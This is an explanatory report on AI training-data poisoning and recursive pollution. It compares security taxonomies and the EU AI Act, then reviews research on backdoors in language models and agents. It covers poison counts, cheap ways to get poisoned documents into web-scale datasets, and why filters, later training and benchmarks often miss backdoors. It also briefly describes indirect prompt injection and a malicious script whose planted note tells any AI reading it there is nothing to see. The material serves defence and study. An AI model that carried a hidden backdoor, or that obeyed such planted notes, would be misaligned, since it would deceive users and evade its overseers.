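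BIML thought regulators should deal with foundation models before the products that companies build on them. It called controlling how people use language models without controlling their design "folly". This follows from the division of the risks, since a translation company can't fix a fault in data that it isn't allowed to see.

McGraw rejected testing as an alternative, for much the same reason he had called penetration tests badness-ometers. He was angry that the White House had backed a plan for hackers to attack AI models at DEF CON, a security conference. Besides, a customer could not learn from such attacks what the vendor had scraped.

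A list of sources doesn't identify the documents that are wrong. An employee of a respectable health site might use a chatbot to save time and publish a false claim about a drug dose. The list would show only the name of the site, or perhaps just "web crawl, 2024". McGraw partly conceded this, telling Farrow that knowing the sources gives some idea of "what the machine became" but doesn't explain how it works. When Decipher asked whether there was a way round recursive pollution, he said that developers would have to train models on data without the errors, and that somebody would have to decide what counted as an error, which he expected to take philosophers and some wars.

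Disclosure would probably help buyers date the training data more than judge whether it is true. If they knew when the vendor had collected each source, they could at least tell which text came from before the chatbots. If vendors also let outsiders sample the data, researchers could estimate how much generated text the newer sources contained, and so test a premise for which BIML had to rely on judgement.

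### Pollution against poison

Two years later BIML still said that pollution was worse for AI security than poisoning, "especially when it gets recursive", in a social media post reproduced by PulseAugur's *AI security experts debate recursive data pollution vs. poisoning threats*. In CSO Online's *Poisoned truth* (2026), McGraw said that pollution differs from poisoning only in intent. He called recursive pollution the most important long-term risk and said that each round of output is "even more wrong" than the last. This amounts to claiming that *g* in the formula above is greater than 1, but he gave no figures for it.

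Other people in the same article agreed that pollution was the more urgent problem, but they meant a different kind of pollution. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, described companies that feed a model outdated manuals, old drafts and conflicting databases from 13 different places. People wrote most of that material, and the problem he described doesn't require a feedback loop. His experience supports the view that bad data currently does more harm than saboteurs, but it provides little evidence on whether that harm compounds.

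The scarcity of known poisoning attacks doesn't resolve the question either. Lee said that most examples were still demonstrations. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike said that his firm had caught poisoning in real use, but his example was a malicious script in which the attacker had left a note telling any AI reading it that there was nothing to see. Such a note targets a model already in use, not its training data. A careful poisoner would try to stay hidden, and CSO Online also reported research in which as few as 250 malicious documents poisoned a language model.

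Intent also matters for defence, because someone who poisons data deliberately can adapt to a filter. Recursive pollution doesn't adapt, but there is more of it, because it comes from everyone who publishes model output without checking it. BIML's ranking seems more persuasive as a claim about the long run than as advice on what a company should fix this year.

### No meter for security

Better measurement might resolve such disputes, but BIML doubts that it is available. *No Security Meter for AI* (2026), which introduced BIML's May 2026 report of the same name, argues that benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, don't work even for ordinary capabilities. They tend to measure narrow performance, and publishing them contaminates them, because the questions can end up in the training data of the models they are meant to test. This happens in much the same way as recursive pollution,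 when material on the public web is scraped for later training data. BIML also cites researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who found that a program could get near-perfect scores on eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents without completing any of the tasks.

Security is even harder to measure, since it depends on the whole system and on how people use it. BIML warns that a model that does well on security tasks, such as finding holes in software, is not necessarily secure. It also again compares the field to software security in the 1990s. Specialists now talk mostly about prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model will read) and red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), much as those in 1998 concentrated on buffer overflows and penetration tests. Others also found the field immature. Fortune (2026) had reported in April that there was no settled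 view of what it means to measure an AI system's security, and the security writer Bruce Schneier called the BIML paper a "good report" when he reprinted its summary in *On AI Security* (2026).

Software companies eventually stopped looking for a single score and began to assess how they worked. They reviewed code and designs, then compared their practices using standards such as the Building Security In Maturity Model. BIML thinks a similar approach will probably work for AI. In the meantime, it recommends sound assurance processes and cleaning up "WHAT piles", its name for the masses of examples that developers use when they don't know how to program a task directly.

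This advice is consistent with BIML's ranking, since cleaner data would reduce both pollution and poison. But meeting a process standard can only show that a team cleans its data. The team would still need a way to estimate how many wrong documents it had missed.

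## How do other security taxonomies classify poisoning and feedback loops?

Most other security taxonomies for AI classify attacks, so they have a clear place for data poisoning but often none for unintended feedback loops. BIML's lists cover both because BIML started from the design of the system. Other groups started from an attacker's goals, the steps of an attack or practitioners' concerns, so their taxonomies treat loops differently.

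Two cases make the schemes easier to compare. Suppose a travel insurer retrains its customer chatbot every year on text that a crawler collects from the web. In the planted-pages case, a troublemaker publishes pages claiming that the insurer's cheapest policy covers missed trains, which it doesn't. In the scraped-answers case, nobody intends harm. The chatbot makes the same false claim, the insurer publishes its answers on a help page, and the crawler collects them. Either way, the next training set contains the false claim.

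### NIST's two documents

The current edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published in March 2025. On the report's web page, NIST notes an error on page x, where the index of attacks begins, that it plans to correct in a later revision.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The system is either predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, or generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. The stage is training or deployment. The attacker may want to make the system unusable for other people (availability), make it give the answers the attacker wants (integrity), or get private information (privacy). For generative AI there is a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the developer's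 restrictions on a model. Capabilities are what the attacker controls, such as part of the training data. Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the system, to black-box, where the attacker knows little or nothing.

The planted pages fit this scheme as a training-time attack on a generative system by someone who controls some of the training data, probably knows little about the model, and wants to damage its integrity. The index lists this as data poisoning (NISTAML.013) and repeats the number under availability, for an attacker who instead wants to ruin the chatbot for everyone. Vassilev and colleagues describe one practical way to get false pages into a training set. Some publishers release a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a few of those domains and replace their contents.

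A planted page can also serve a different class of attack, which NIST calls indirect prompt injection. In this attack, the attacker hides instructions in the page, and the chatbot reads them while answering a customer. The attacker controls a resource that the finished model consults, and the training data may be clean. The phrase "poisoned a web page" could therefore describe either of two problems, which have different remedies.

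AI 100-2 does not cover the scraped answers. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that flaws in design and implementation can cause failures without any adversary, such as inaccuracy, but they put these outside the scope of the report. The classification wouldn't work for the scraped answers anyway. An analyst could fill in the type of system and the stage, but not the attacker's goal, capabilities or knowledge, because there is no attacker.

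NIST does cover model collapse in another document, its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1), published in July 2024 as a companion to its general framework for managing AI risk. The profile names twelve types of risk, including confidently stated falsehoods and environmental damage. It lists model collapse under "harmful bias and homogenization" and describes it as a result of relying too heavily on synthetic (generated) data in training, so that some data points disappear from the new model's output. It lists data poisoning separately, under information security.

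The profile also suggests that developers assess how much of their training data is synthetic and check that the data isn't too uniform or largely the product of generative AI. This is more specific than BIML's 2020 advice to look for loops and avoid them, though NIST sets no limit on the proportion of synthetic data. These checks suit model collapse in NIST's sense, which is about lost variety, better than the insurer's problem, which is a particular false sentence. That sentence could do damage even in a training set that is varied and almost entirely human-written.

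### MITRE's catalogue of techniques

MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders break into ordinary computer networks. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) describes tactics as the "why" of an attack, the adversary's goal at each stage, and techniques as the "how". An attack normally involves several tactics, beginning with reconnaissance, where the attacker gathers information about the system, and ending with impact.

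The ATLAS catalogue changes quickly. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 version had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies. Version 5.4.0, from February 2026, reportedly had 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 42 case studies. However, according to another guide to ATLAS, counts for recent versions come mainly from a security vendor, not from MITRE's own log. Several additions concern AI agents (models that can use tools and take actions), including the technique of publishing a poisoned tool for other people's agents to use.

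The September version also introduced a rating for the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible" means that the technique has been shown to work in a research or academic setting. The ratings are useful for poisoning, because a security team may want to know whether anyone has done it outside a laboratory.

The planted pages match the ATLAS technique *Poison Training Data*. It belongs to two tactics, resource development (preparing the means of attack) and persistence (keeping a foothold), because the poison goes in before the attack itself and stays in the model afterwards. ATLAS has no technique for the scraped answers, because every technique belongs to at least one tactic and every tactic is an adversary's goal. Even *Erode Dataset Integrity*, whose name fits the insurer's problem well, involves an adversary who sets out to make a dataset less useful.

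MITRE organizes the catalogue this way because it wants defenders to rehearse attacks. In May 2026, it described scripts for these rehearsals, beginning with prompt injection against an organization's chatbot (MITRE, 2026). A defender can run that attack in an afternoon and see what the chatbot does. A feedback loop that takes a year to pass through a crawler and a training run is much harder to rehearse.

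### OWASP's lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a volunteer organization known for its lists of the ten worst security problems in web software. It also has several such lists for AI, including one for agents that it first published in December 2025. Its Machine Learning Security Top 10 dates from 2023, and OWASP describes it as a draft that changes frequently. The second entry on that list is data poisoning, which covers the planted pages.

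The eighth entry in the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10, model skewing, mentions feedback loops. Security Boulevard's *Reviewing the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 Risks* (2023) describes it as attackers exploiting the feedback process in MLOps, the routine a company uses to run and update its models. In OWASP's example, an attacker who wants a loan feeds a bank's system false records showing that it approved risky applicants in the past. The bank retrains its model on those records, which makes the attacker's application look better.

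The model skewing entry largely assumes an attacker, as its controls show. *ML08:2023 モデル歪曲 (Model Skewing)*, a Japanese translation of the entry, recommends limiting access to the feedback loop to authorized staff and using digital signatures or checksums to confirm that feedback data is authentic. The insurer's help page would pass both tests because authorized staff published the answers and the answers really did come from the insurer. Other controls might catch the false answer, such as cleaning the data before training and comparing the model's predictions with actual outcomes. The entry also recommends retraining regularly on updated and verified data, which is good advice if the verification works but passes the false answer to the next model if it doesn't.

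OWASP maintains its Top 10 for LLM Applications better than its machine learning list, and published the current edition in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that data and model poisoning fell from fourth place to fifth, while misinformation rose from ninth to seventh. The planted pages clearly belong under poisoning. The scraped answers are harder to place because they share features with both poisoning and misinformation.

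OWASP's account of poisoning is slightly inconsistent about whether it requires an attacker. In the previous edition, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* defines data poisoning as manipulation and calls it an integrity attack. Yet its list of common examples includes unverified training data, which can make a model's output biased or wrong, without mentioning tampering. One of its scenarios involves only unfiltered toxic data. An insurer following the definition would leave out the scraped answers, while one following the examples would probably include them.

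Misinformation requires no attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) gives the new definition as incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that seems credible enough to influence a person, an automated process or an agent. Biased data is one of the causes. The definition covers the chatbot's first wrong answer and the next model's repetition of it, but not the step in between, in which the insurer publishes the answer and its own crawler collects it. BIML's looping entry covers that step, which is the one the insurer could most easily interrupt.

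OWASP also has a separate 2026 guide to data risks in generative AI, the *GenAI Data Security Initiative*. It lists an entry on "Synthetic Data, Anonymization & Transformation Pitfalls" and another on integrity attacks through data poisoning. The first entry groups synthetic data with anonymization, which suggests that it is mostly about privacy, where people use synthetic records to replace real ones, and less about models training on their own errors.

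### Microsoft's division by intent

Microsoft's *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) divides failures into intentional ones, which an active adversary causes, and unintentional ones, where the system does something formally correct but unsafe. It lists eleven intentional failures, including poisoning, and six unintentional ones.

The planted pages are a poisoning attack. The scraped answers ought to be among the unintentional failures, but none of the six describes a model's output returning to its training data. The closest is probably distributional shift, in which a system runs in conditions unlike those it was tested in. The insurer's problem is closer to the opposite, because its new training data is too similar to the old model's output. The other unintentional failures are reward hacking (scoring well in a way the designers didn't intend),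 side effects, natural adversarial examples, common corruptions such as blurred images, and incomplete testing.

In 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team published a taxonomy of failures in AI agents, which doesn't replace the 2019 list for ordinary models. It separates security failures from safety failures and new problems from familiar ones. Its main worked example is another attack, in which someone plants instructions in an email assistant's memory.

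### The two cases side by side

| Scheme and edition | Sorted by | Planted pages | Scraped answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIML, 2020 | Component of the design | Poisoning, under datasets | Looping, under raw data |
| BIML, 2024 | Component, with 23 risks in the vendor's black box | Poison in the data | Recursive pollution |
| Vassilev and colleagues (NIST AI 100-2), March 2025 | Type of system, stage, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge | Data poisoning | None; outside the stated scope |
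| NIST AI 600-1, July 2024 | Type of risk | Information security | Model collapse, under harmful bias and homogenization |
| ATLAS 5.4.0, February 2026 | The attacker's tactics and techniques | Poison Training Data | None |
| OWASP machine learning list, 2023 draft | Ten leading attacks | Data poisoning | None; model skewing is similar but needs an attacker |
| OWASP language model list, August 2026 | Practitioners' votes, adjusted for recorded incidents | Data and model poisoning | Partly under misinformation, which leaves out the return to training |
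| Microsoft failure modes, 2019 | Intent | Poisoning attack | Unintentional in principle, but no matching entry |

All eight schemes have a category for the planted pages. Only BIML's two lists and NIST's generative AI profile have one that fits the scraped answers reasonably well, and the profile's category fits a loss of variety better than it fits false statements.

AI 100-2 and ATLAS omit accidental feedback loops because every entry in them requires an adversary. Microsoft's taxonomy has a category for accidents, so it could have included them, but in 2019 few people were worried about models learning from one another's text. BIML identified the risk a few months later, perhaps because its diagram had raw data at one end and outputs at the other.

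### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses both poisoning and feedback loops. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. High-risk systems are those in listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and some that are part of products already under EU safety rules.

The fourth paragraph, on robustness, covers feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the input for future operations, and must address any such loop with suitable measures. The fifth paragraph, on cybersecurity, covers data poisoning. Developers must take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that try to manipulate the training data. The same paragraph also mentions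 tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

The law distinguishes accidents from attacks but holds the same company responsible for both, which seems sensible. But its paragraph on feedback loops is narrow. It refers to biased outputs, and it is debatable whether a simple factual error counts as bias. It also covers only systems that continue to learn, so a company that replaces one frozen model with another could argue that the paragraph doesn't apply.

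Article 10, on training data, partly closes this gap. It requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their datasets for biases that could affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, especially where outputs influence inputs for future operations. This applies to the data for any trained high-risk model, including a frozen one, but it concerns bias rather than error in general.

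None of this would apply to the travel insurer, because the Act treats systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance as high-risk, but not a chatbot that answers questions about missed trains. If the same company used a model to price health cover, both paragraphs of Article 15 could apply. For example, the model might overcharge people from one district, who would then buy cover elsewhere, so the company would never collect the claims data that could correct the price.

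None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), EU amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

### Should security taxonomies require an adversary?

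The OWASP AI Exchange, a collection of draft guidance that feeds into European and international standards, defines security narrowly as preventing unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. The insurer authorized its own crawler to read its own help page, so by this definition it has a quality problem, not a security problem. One attraction of this narrow view is that a different team might well be better at fixing the problem.

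Authorization doesn't clearly separate poisoning from feedback loops, though. Anyone may publish a web page, and the person who planted the false pages didn't need to break into anything. Microsoft's 2019 list marks poisoning as an attack that doesn't violate the traditional idea of authorized access. OWASP instead counts manipulating a model's behaviour as a kind of unauthorized modification. The difference between poisoning and a feedback loop is then the intention behind the page.

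Intention matters because a poisoner can adapt, so a defender has to test against the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues give this as their main reason for studying white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, although such attackers are rare in practice. For the scraped answers, the insurer would learn more from a typical case. It could sample its published answers, count the wrong ones, and roughly estimate what the crawler will collect. A taxonomy that mixed the two problems might encourage people to test poisoning defences on ordinary mistakes, which would make the defences look better than they are.

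Size is another reason to leave out errors that no attacker causes. Vassilev and colleagues count more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024, and their report is already long. They also leave out ordinary attacks on the computers that AI runs on, because other taxonomies cover those. If they added every kind of error that occurs without an attacker, a security engineer would have trouble finding the attacks in the report.

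The main argument against sorting by intention is that the data usually doesn't reveal it. Suppose the insurer finds a page that wrongly says its cheapest policy covers missed trains. The page may come from a saboteur, a travel blogger who asked the chatbot, or a blogger who misread the policy. The engineer deciding whether to include the page in the training set will probably never find out which, but a scheme that sorts by intention requires her to know the cause before she can look up the problem.

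OWASP's 2025 entry on poisoning recommends tracking where data came from and how it was transformed, checking that it is legitimate, and comparing the model's output with trusted sources. All of these would also help with model-generated answers scraped into training data. TechRadar's *Model collapse* goes further and presents collapse itself as a new threat for security teams, because a cycle of errors and noise makes the systems they protect less reliable. That is close to BIML's view that an unreliable system can't be secure. It would also make security teams responsible for nearly everything, which may be more than they can do well.

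OWASP's 2026 list adds some evidence about which problems people overlook. For the first time, OWASP compared its members' votes with a collection of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. Invicti reports that the votes counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. Misinformation came near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record, the widest gap on the list. To see how little a quarter-weight can do, suppose an entry came ninth in the vote and second in the record. If OWASP averaged the ranks, the result would be

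0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25

and the entry would still end up in the lower half.

This suggests that security practitioners underrate failures that need no attacker. But the incident record is also biased. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten if ranked on incidents alone, which OWASP attributes to companies defending against it so hard that fewer successful attacks reach a public database. The record also contains little information about feedback loops. People report a wrong answer when it causes trouble, but hardly anyone could trace it to a help page that a crawler had collected a year before.

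The narrow scope seems right for a catalogue of attacks, but it causes trouble when a company treats the catalogue as its whole list of risks. Cross-references between schemes don't necessarily help. OWASP's 2026 list has expanded mappings, with an appendix that links its ten entries to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and NIST AI 600-1. An insurer that starts from the poisoning entry can follow it to related advice elsewhere. But the list has no entry for a chatbot's answers coming back as training data, so a team that works only from the list has nothing to look up in the appendix, even though NIST AI 600-1 includes advice on that problem.

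## How much data must an attacker control to poison a model?

An attacker may need only a few hundred documents to plant a simple backdoor in a language model, however large the training set is. In BIML's 2020 analysis, McGraw and colleagues advise engineers to consider what fraction of the training data an attacker can control. But a few hundred documents are such a small fraction of a modern training set that an engineer who took this advice literally would probably dismiss the risk. Fraction can still be the right measure, depending largely on what the attacker wants.

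### What the attacker wants

Suppose a competitor wants to harm the translation service. Availability poisoning would make all its translations worse, so that customers leave. Targeted poisoning would make it translate one brand name as an insult for every customer, without affecting other translations. A backdoor would produce the insult only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase, so someone must later enter that trigger for the attack to work. The competitor can probably change only public web pages. A contractor who writes sample translations has access to a smaller and more influential dataset, and an employee might have access to everything.

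Fraction suits availability poisoning best, because the bad text competes with all the good text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared language models trained on partly corrupted text with matching models trained on clean text. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law in the poisoned fraction ε:

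Δ ≈ C × ε^a

C and *a* are constants fitted to the results. If *a* is 1, doubling the poisoned fraction ε doubles the damage, and if *a* is 2, it quadruples it. A standard argument predicts that *a* is 2, because a well-trained model's parameters are near a minimum of its error. A little poison moves them by a distance proportional to ε, and error near a smooth minimum rises with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues found exponents that weren't whole numbers and that changed with model size and training length. They suggest that rare but informative examples are responsible, because a training process that learns more from such examples also gives poison more influence. However, for a given amount of training text, the number of poisoned documents rises with the fraction, so these runs can't fully separate the effects of the two.

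Targeted poisoning is harder to assess. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) gives the example of a traffic system that classifies vehicles by sound and mistakes a heavy vehicle for a passenger car in a weight-restricted zone. For *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), researchers put false medical information into a popular training dataset. Even a small amount could produce harmful models, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site. AMPLYFI's *Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the amount as 0.001 percent of the training data. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), that would be 2.6 million tokens, or about 1,500 documents of 1,700 tokens each.

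An attacker's share of the text on the targeted topic may be a better measure than their share of the whole dataset, because a false claim about a rarely prescribed drug competes mainly with other text about that drug. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* shows that terms for depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most frequent medical concepts in the dataset, while names of specific medications were among the rarest. A hundred false pages would make up a far larger share of the text on one of those medications than of the text on strokes.

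Some evidence suggests that the poisoned fraction of the training data matters for this kind of attack. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text with a little poison that favoured one company over a competitor, testing the same poisoned fractions at every size. At a given fraction, the largest model trained on 20 times as much poison as the smallest, because it trained on 20 times as much text, yet its preferences shifted by about the same amount. If only the number of poisoned documents mattered, the largest model's preferences should have shifted more, unless the smallest model had already learned the preference about as well as it could.

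### 250 documents in 260 billion tokens

For backdoors, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter much more than their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports the main experiment, by a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. For the two smaller models, the team also tried half and double that amount.

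Researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. The documents were designed to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers trained three models for each combination of settings, 72 in total. They compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

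The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. For each model, the table shows what share of the training text they made up and how many documents the attack would have needed if that share had to be the same as for the smallest model.

| Model | Training text | Share of 250 documents | Documents needed at a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 250 |
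| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

An analyst who extrapolated from the smallest model, assuming that an attacker must control a fixed fraction of the training data, would have overestimated the poisoned data needed for the largest model by a factor of more than 20. The error would grow with the size of the training set. Larger training sets also include more pages that outsiders can edit, so based on these results, backdoors get easier to plant as models grow.

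Souly and colleagues found in other settings, too, that success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They continued training an existing model of 6.9 billion parameters so that a trigger made it switch from English to German, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 percent. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many fell into the same training step, perhaps because the model has to make a certain number of separate adjustments.

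They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, with 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They fitted a formula for the success rate S, where *n* is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples:

S = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

As β grows, the exponent on *n* shrinks towards zero, so dataset size hardly matters. For a success rate of 80 percent, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples when *n* is 1,000 and about 34 when *n* is 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

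This pattern probably occurs because clean text almost never contains the trigger. Adding more clean text therefore doesn't train the model on how to respond to the trigger, so it doesn't counteract the poisoned examples. It can counteract false claims about strokes, because clean text contains many accurate ones.

### More complex behaviour

Models learn to produce gibberish easily, and 250 poisoned examples aren't enough for every attack. *SilentCall* (2026) tested backdoors that make an AI agent use a tool without the user's knowledge. Across 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, none with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when those examples made up nearly half the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples and had no consistent relationship to the poisoned share of the data. These results support measuring poisoning by the number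 of examples rather than their share, but the number needed was several times higher than 250.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a command-line agent run an attacker's command. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch. The attack never worked in five runs with 250 poisoned documents. With 2,500, the largest model produced the command for 1.4 percent of prompts in a single run, given 32 attempts at each prompt. With about 500,000, or 0.1 percent of the text, the average success rate was 92.7 percent for one type of trigger and 10.5 percent for another.

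These counts aren't directly comparable with Souly and colleagues' figures, because the documents differ in length. Based on Hu and colleagues' percentages, their documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 2,500 of them contained about 500,000 tokens and 250 contained about 50,000. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, which is close to the total for Hu and colleagues' 2,500. Document length therefore explains some of the apparent gap between the two experiments, though the harder behaviour probably accounts for much of it.

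The number of poisoned documents didn't predict success well either. With the less effective trigger, 50,000 poisoned documents produced success rates of 0.6, 20.8 and 0.8 percent in the small, medium and large models. The poisoned share of the training data fell steadily from the small model to the large one, so it doesn't explain why the medium model had the highest rate. Chance may have played a large part, because each figure comes from one run, and success rates in three runs of the large model at the highest dose ranged from 3.8 to 20 percent.

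For backdoors, an engineer should therefore ask how many documents one outsider could get into the training set. A count of 250 is cause for concern, but a smaller count may not be safe.

### Getting the documents in

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that outsiders could poison training data. They studied two attacks on ten popular datasets. In the first, the attacker buys lapsed domains that a dataset still lists. In the second, the attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia shortly before someone takes a snapshot of it, so that the snapshot preserves the edit even if moderators soon undo it. The researchers knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time.

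*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that an attacker could poison 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, for about $60. Souly and colleagues cite another 2023 estimate that an attacker might alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27 percent of a typical language model's training set. If a few hundred documents are enough to poison a model, either method would give an attacker control of far more data than necessary.

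Graf and colleagues estimated how much of the web could carry poison in public comments. They simulated the comments, so as not to interfere with real sites. They detected comments on 3.4 percent of the pages they sampled. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments, and 5.5 percent of the affected pages then passed the filters for language and quality:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

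At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the final training set would have to try commenting on about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automation. The rate may be an overestimate, since some sites with comments would reject or delete a stranger's post. Outsiders can also place text in online advertisements, but none of that text reached the training data because the extraction software didn't pick it up.

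### Does later training remove the effect?

Whether the later stages of a language model's training remove a backdoor is probably the most disputed part of the subject.

Souly and colleagues mostly removed the German backdoor from their models by training them to answer German questions in English. The attack's success rate fell almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and a hundred examples reduced it to below 30 percent in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But this training targeted the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't choose examples that way. Ordinary clean text weakened the backdoor much more slowly.

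Two papers from 2026 also tested backdoors planted through fine-tuning. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, clean preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, switched off a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, clean fine-tuning cut a backdoor's success rate from 100 percent to between 7 and 20 percent, depending on the model. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, didn't reliably reduce it further. A backdoor designed to last still worked 21 to 74 percent of the time after the same fine-tuning.

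Hu and colleagues found that further training caused almost no reduction in how often their triggers worked. In their largest model, the more effective trigger worked on 92.0 percent of prompts after clean fine-tuning, 91.3 percent after preference training and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning. Triggers also worked more often in larger models. By contrast, when Graf and colleagues tested company preferences, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect after fine-tuning, while the larger ones kept less than 15 percent.

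The experiments differ in too many ways to support a firm explanation, but later training seems to weaken a backdoor most when it covers the planted behaviour. Preference training on harmful requests teaches a model to refuse them, so it can plausibly weaken a backdoor that stops the model refusing. The later training of Hu and colleagues' agents used ordinary commands, which did not contradict what the agents had learned about the trigger. All these models are small compared with the leading commercial ones, so it is unclear which trend would continue in larger models.

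### What each defence misses

Integrity hashes defend against attackers who buy domains that a dataset links to. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file does. If a dataset's publisher lists a hash beside each web address, users can reject any file that has changed since. Carlini and colleagues supplied patches that added these checks to the most popular download tool. But hashes also reject innocent changes, such as a resized photo. They don't help if a page was already false when the publisher computed the hash, and BIML's advice to keep datasets under version control has the same weakness.

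Carlini and colleagues recommend countering edits timed to a snapshot by collecting pages in random order, or by holding new edits back until trusted moderators have had time to reverse bad ones. Either defense works only if a moderator notices the edit. A slightly wrong drug dose in an encyclopedia article might last longer than a blatant insult, which would probably be removed within a day.

Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight, though this loses some useful data. Such source controls may still let in text that an attacker posts in a trusted news site's comment section. They also do little about people who are supposed to supply data. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, and such datasets are small enough for a few dozen examples to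 matter.

Outlier filters look for examples that don't resemble the rest, so they are best at catching gibberish. The low count makes their job very hard. If an attacker plants 10,000 documents and 250 are enough, the filter has to catch more than 97.5 percent of them:

1 − 250 / 10,000 = 0.975

If the attacker plants 100,000 poisoned documents, a filter has to catch more than 99.75 percent of them to leave fewer than 250. The filter also has to keep good data. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent, it would discard about ten million good documents from a collection of a billion.

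Some filters use the training process to identify poison. Models often learn poisoned examples more easily than clean ones, so a low error can be a sign of poisoning. But *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) found that some clean examples have equally low errors, and no fixed threshold separates the two groups precisely. *SCR* (2026) compares suspect images with a small trusted set, which works only if the developer has a set that nobody has poisoned. *RPP* (2026) offers a mathematical guarantee of detection, but only for triggers above a minimum size. It argues that smaller triggers rarely work anyway. This is reassuring for image classifiers, but it doesn't obviously apply to text.

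Deduplication, the removal of repeated documents, defends against an attacker who posts the same page many times. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, it did not change how many poisoned pages got through, because a planted comment is only a small part of a page and the rest differs from site to site. They also tested rewriting, in which a model rephrases the training text. This removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims, as expected, since a good paraphrase keeps the meaning of the text.

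Ordinary performance tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean model. Reject on Negative Impact, the defence cited in Microsoft's 2019 guidance, would probably not have removed the poisoned data, because the data didn't lower the models' benchmark scores.

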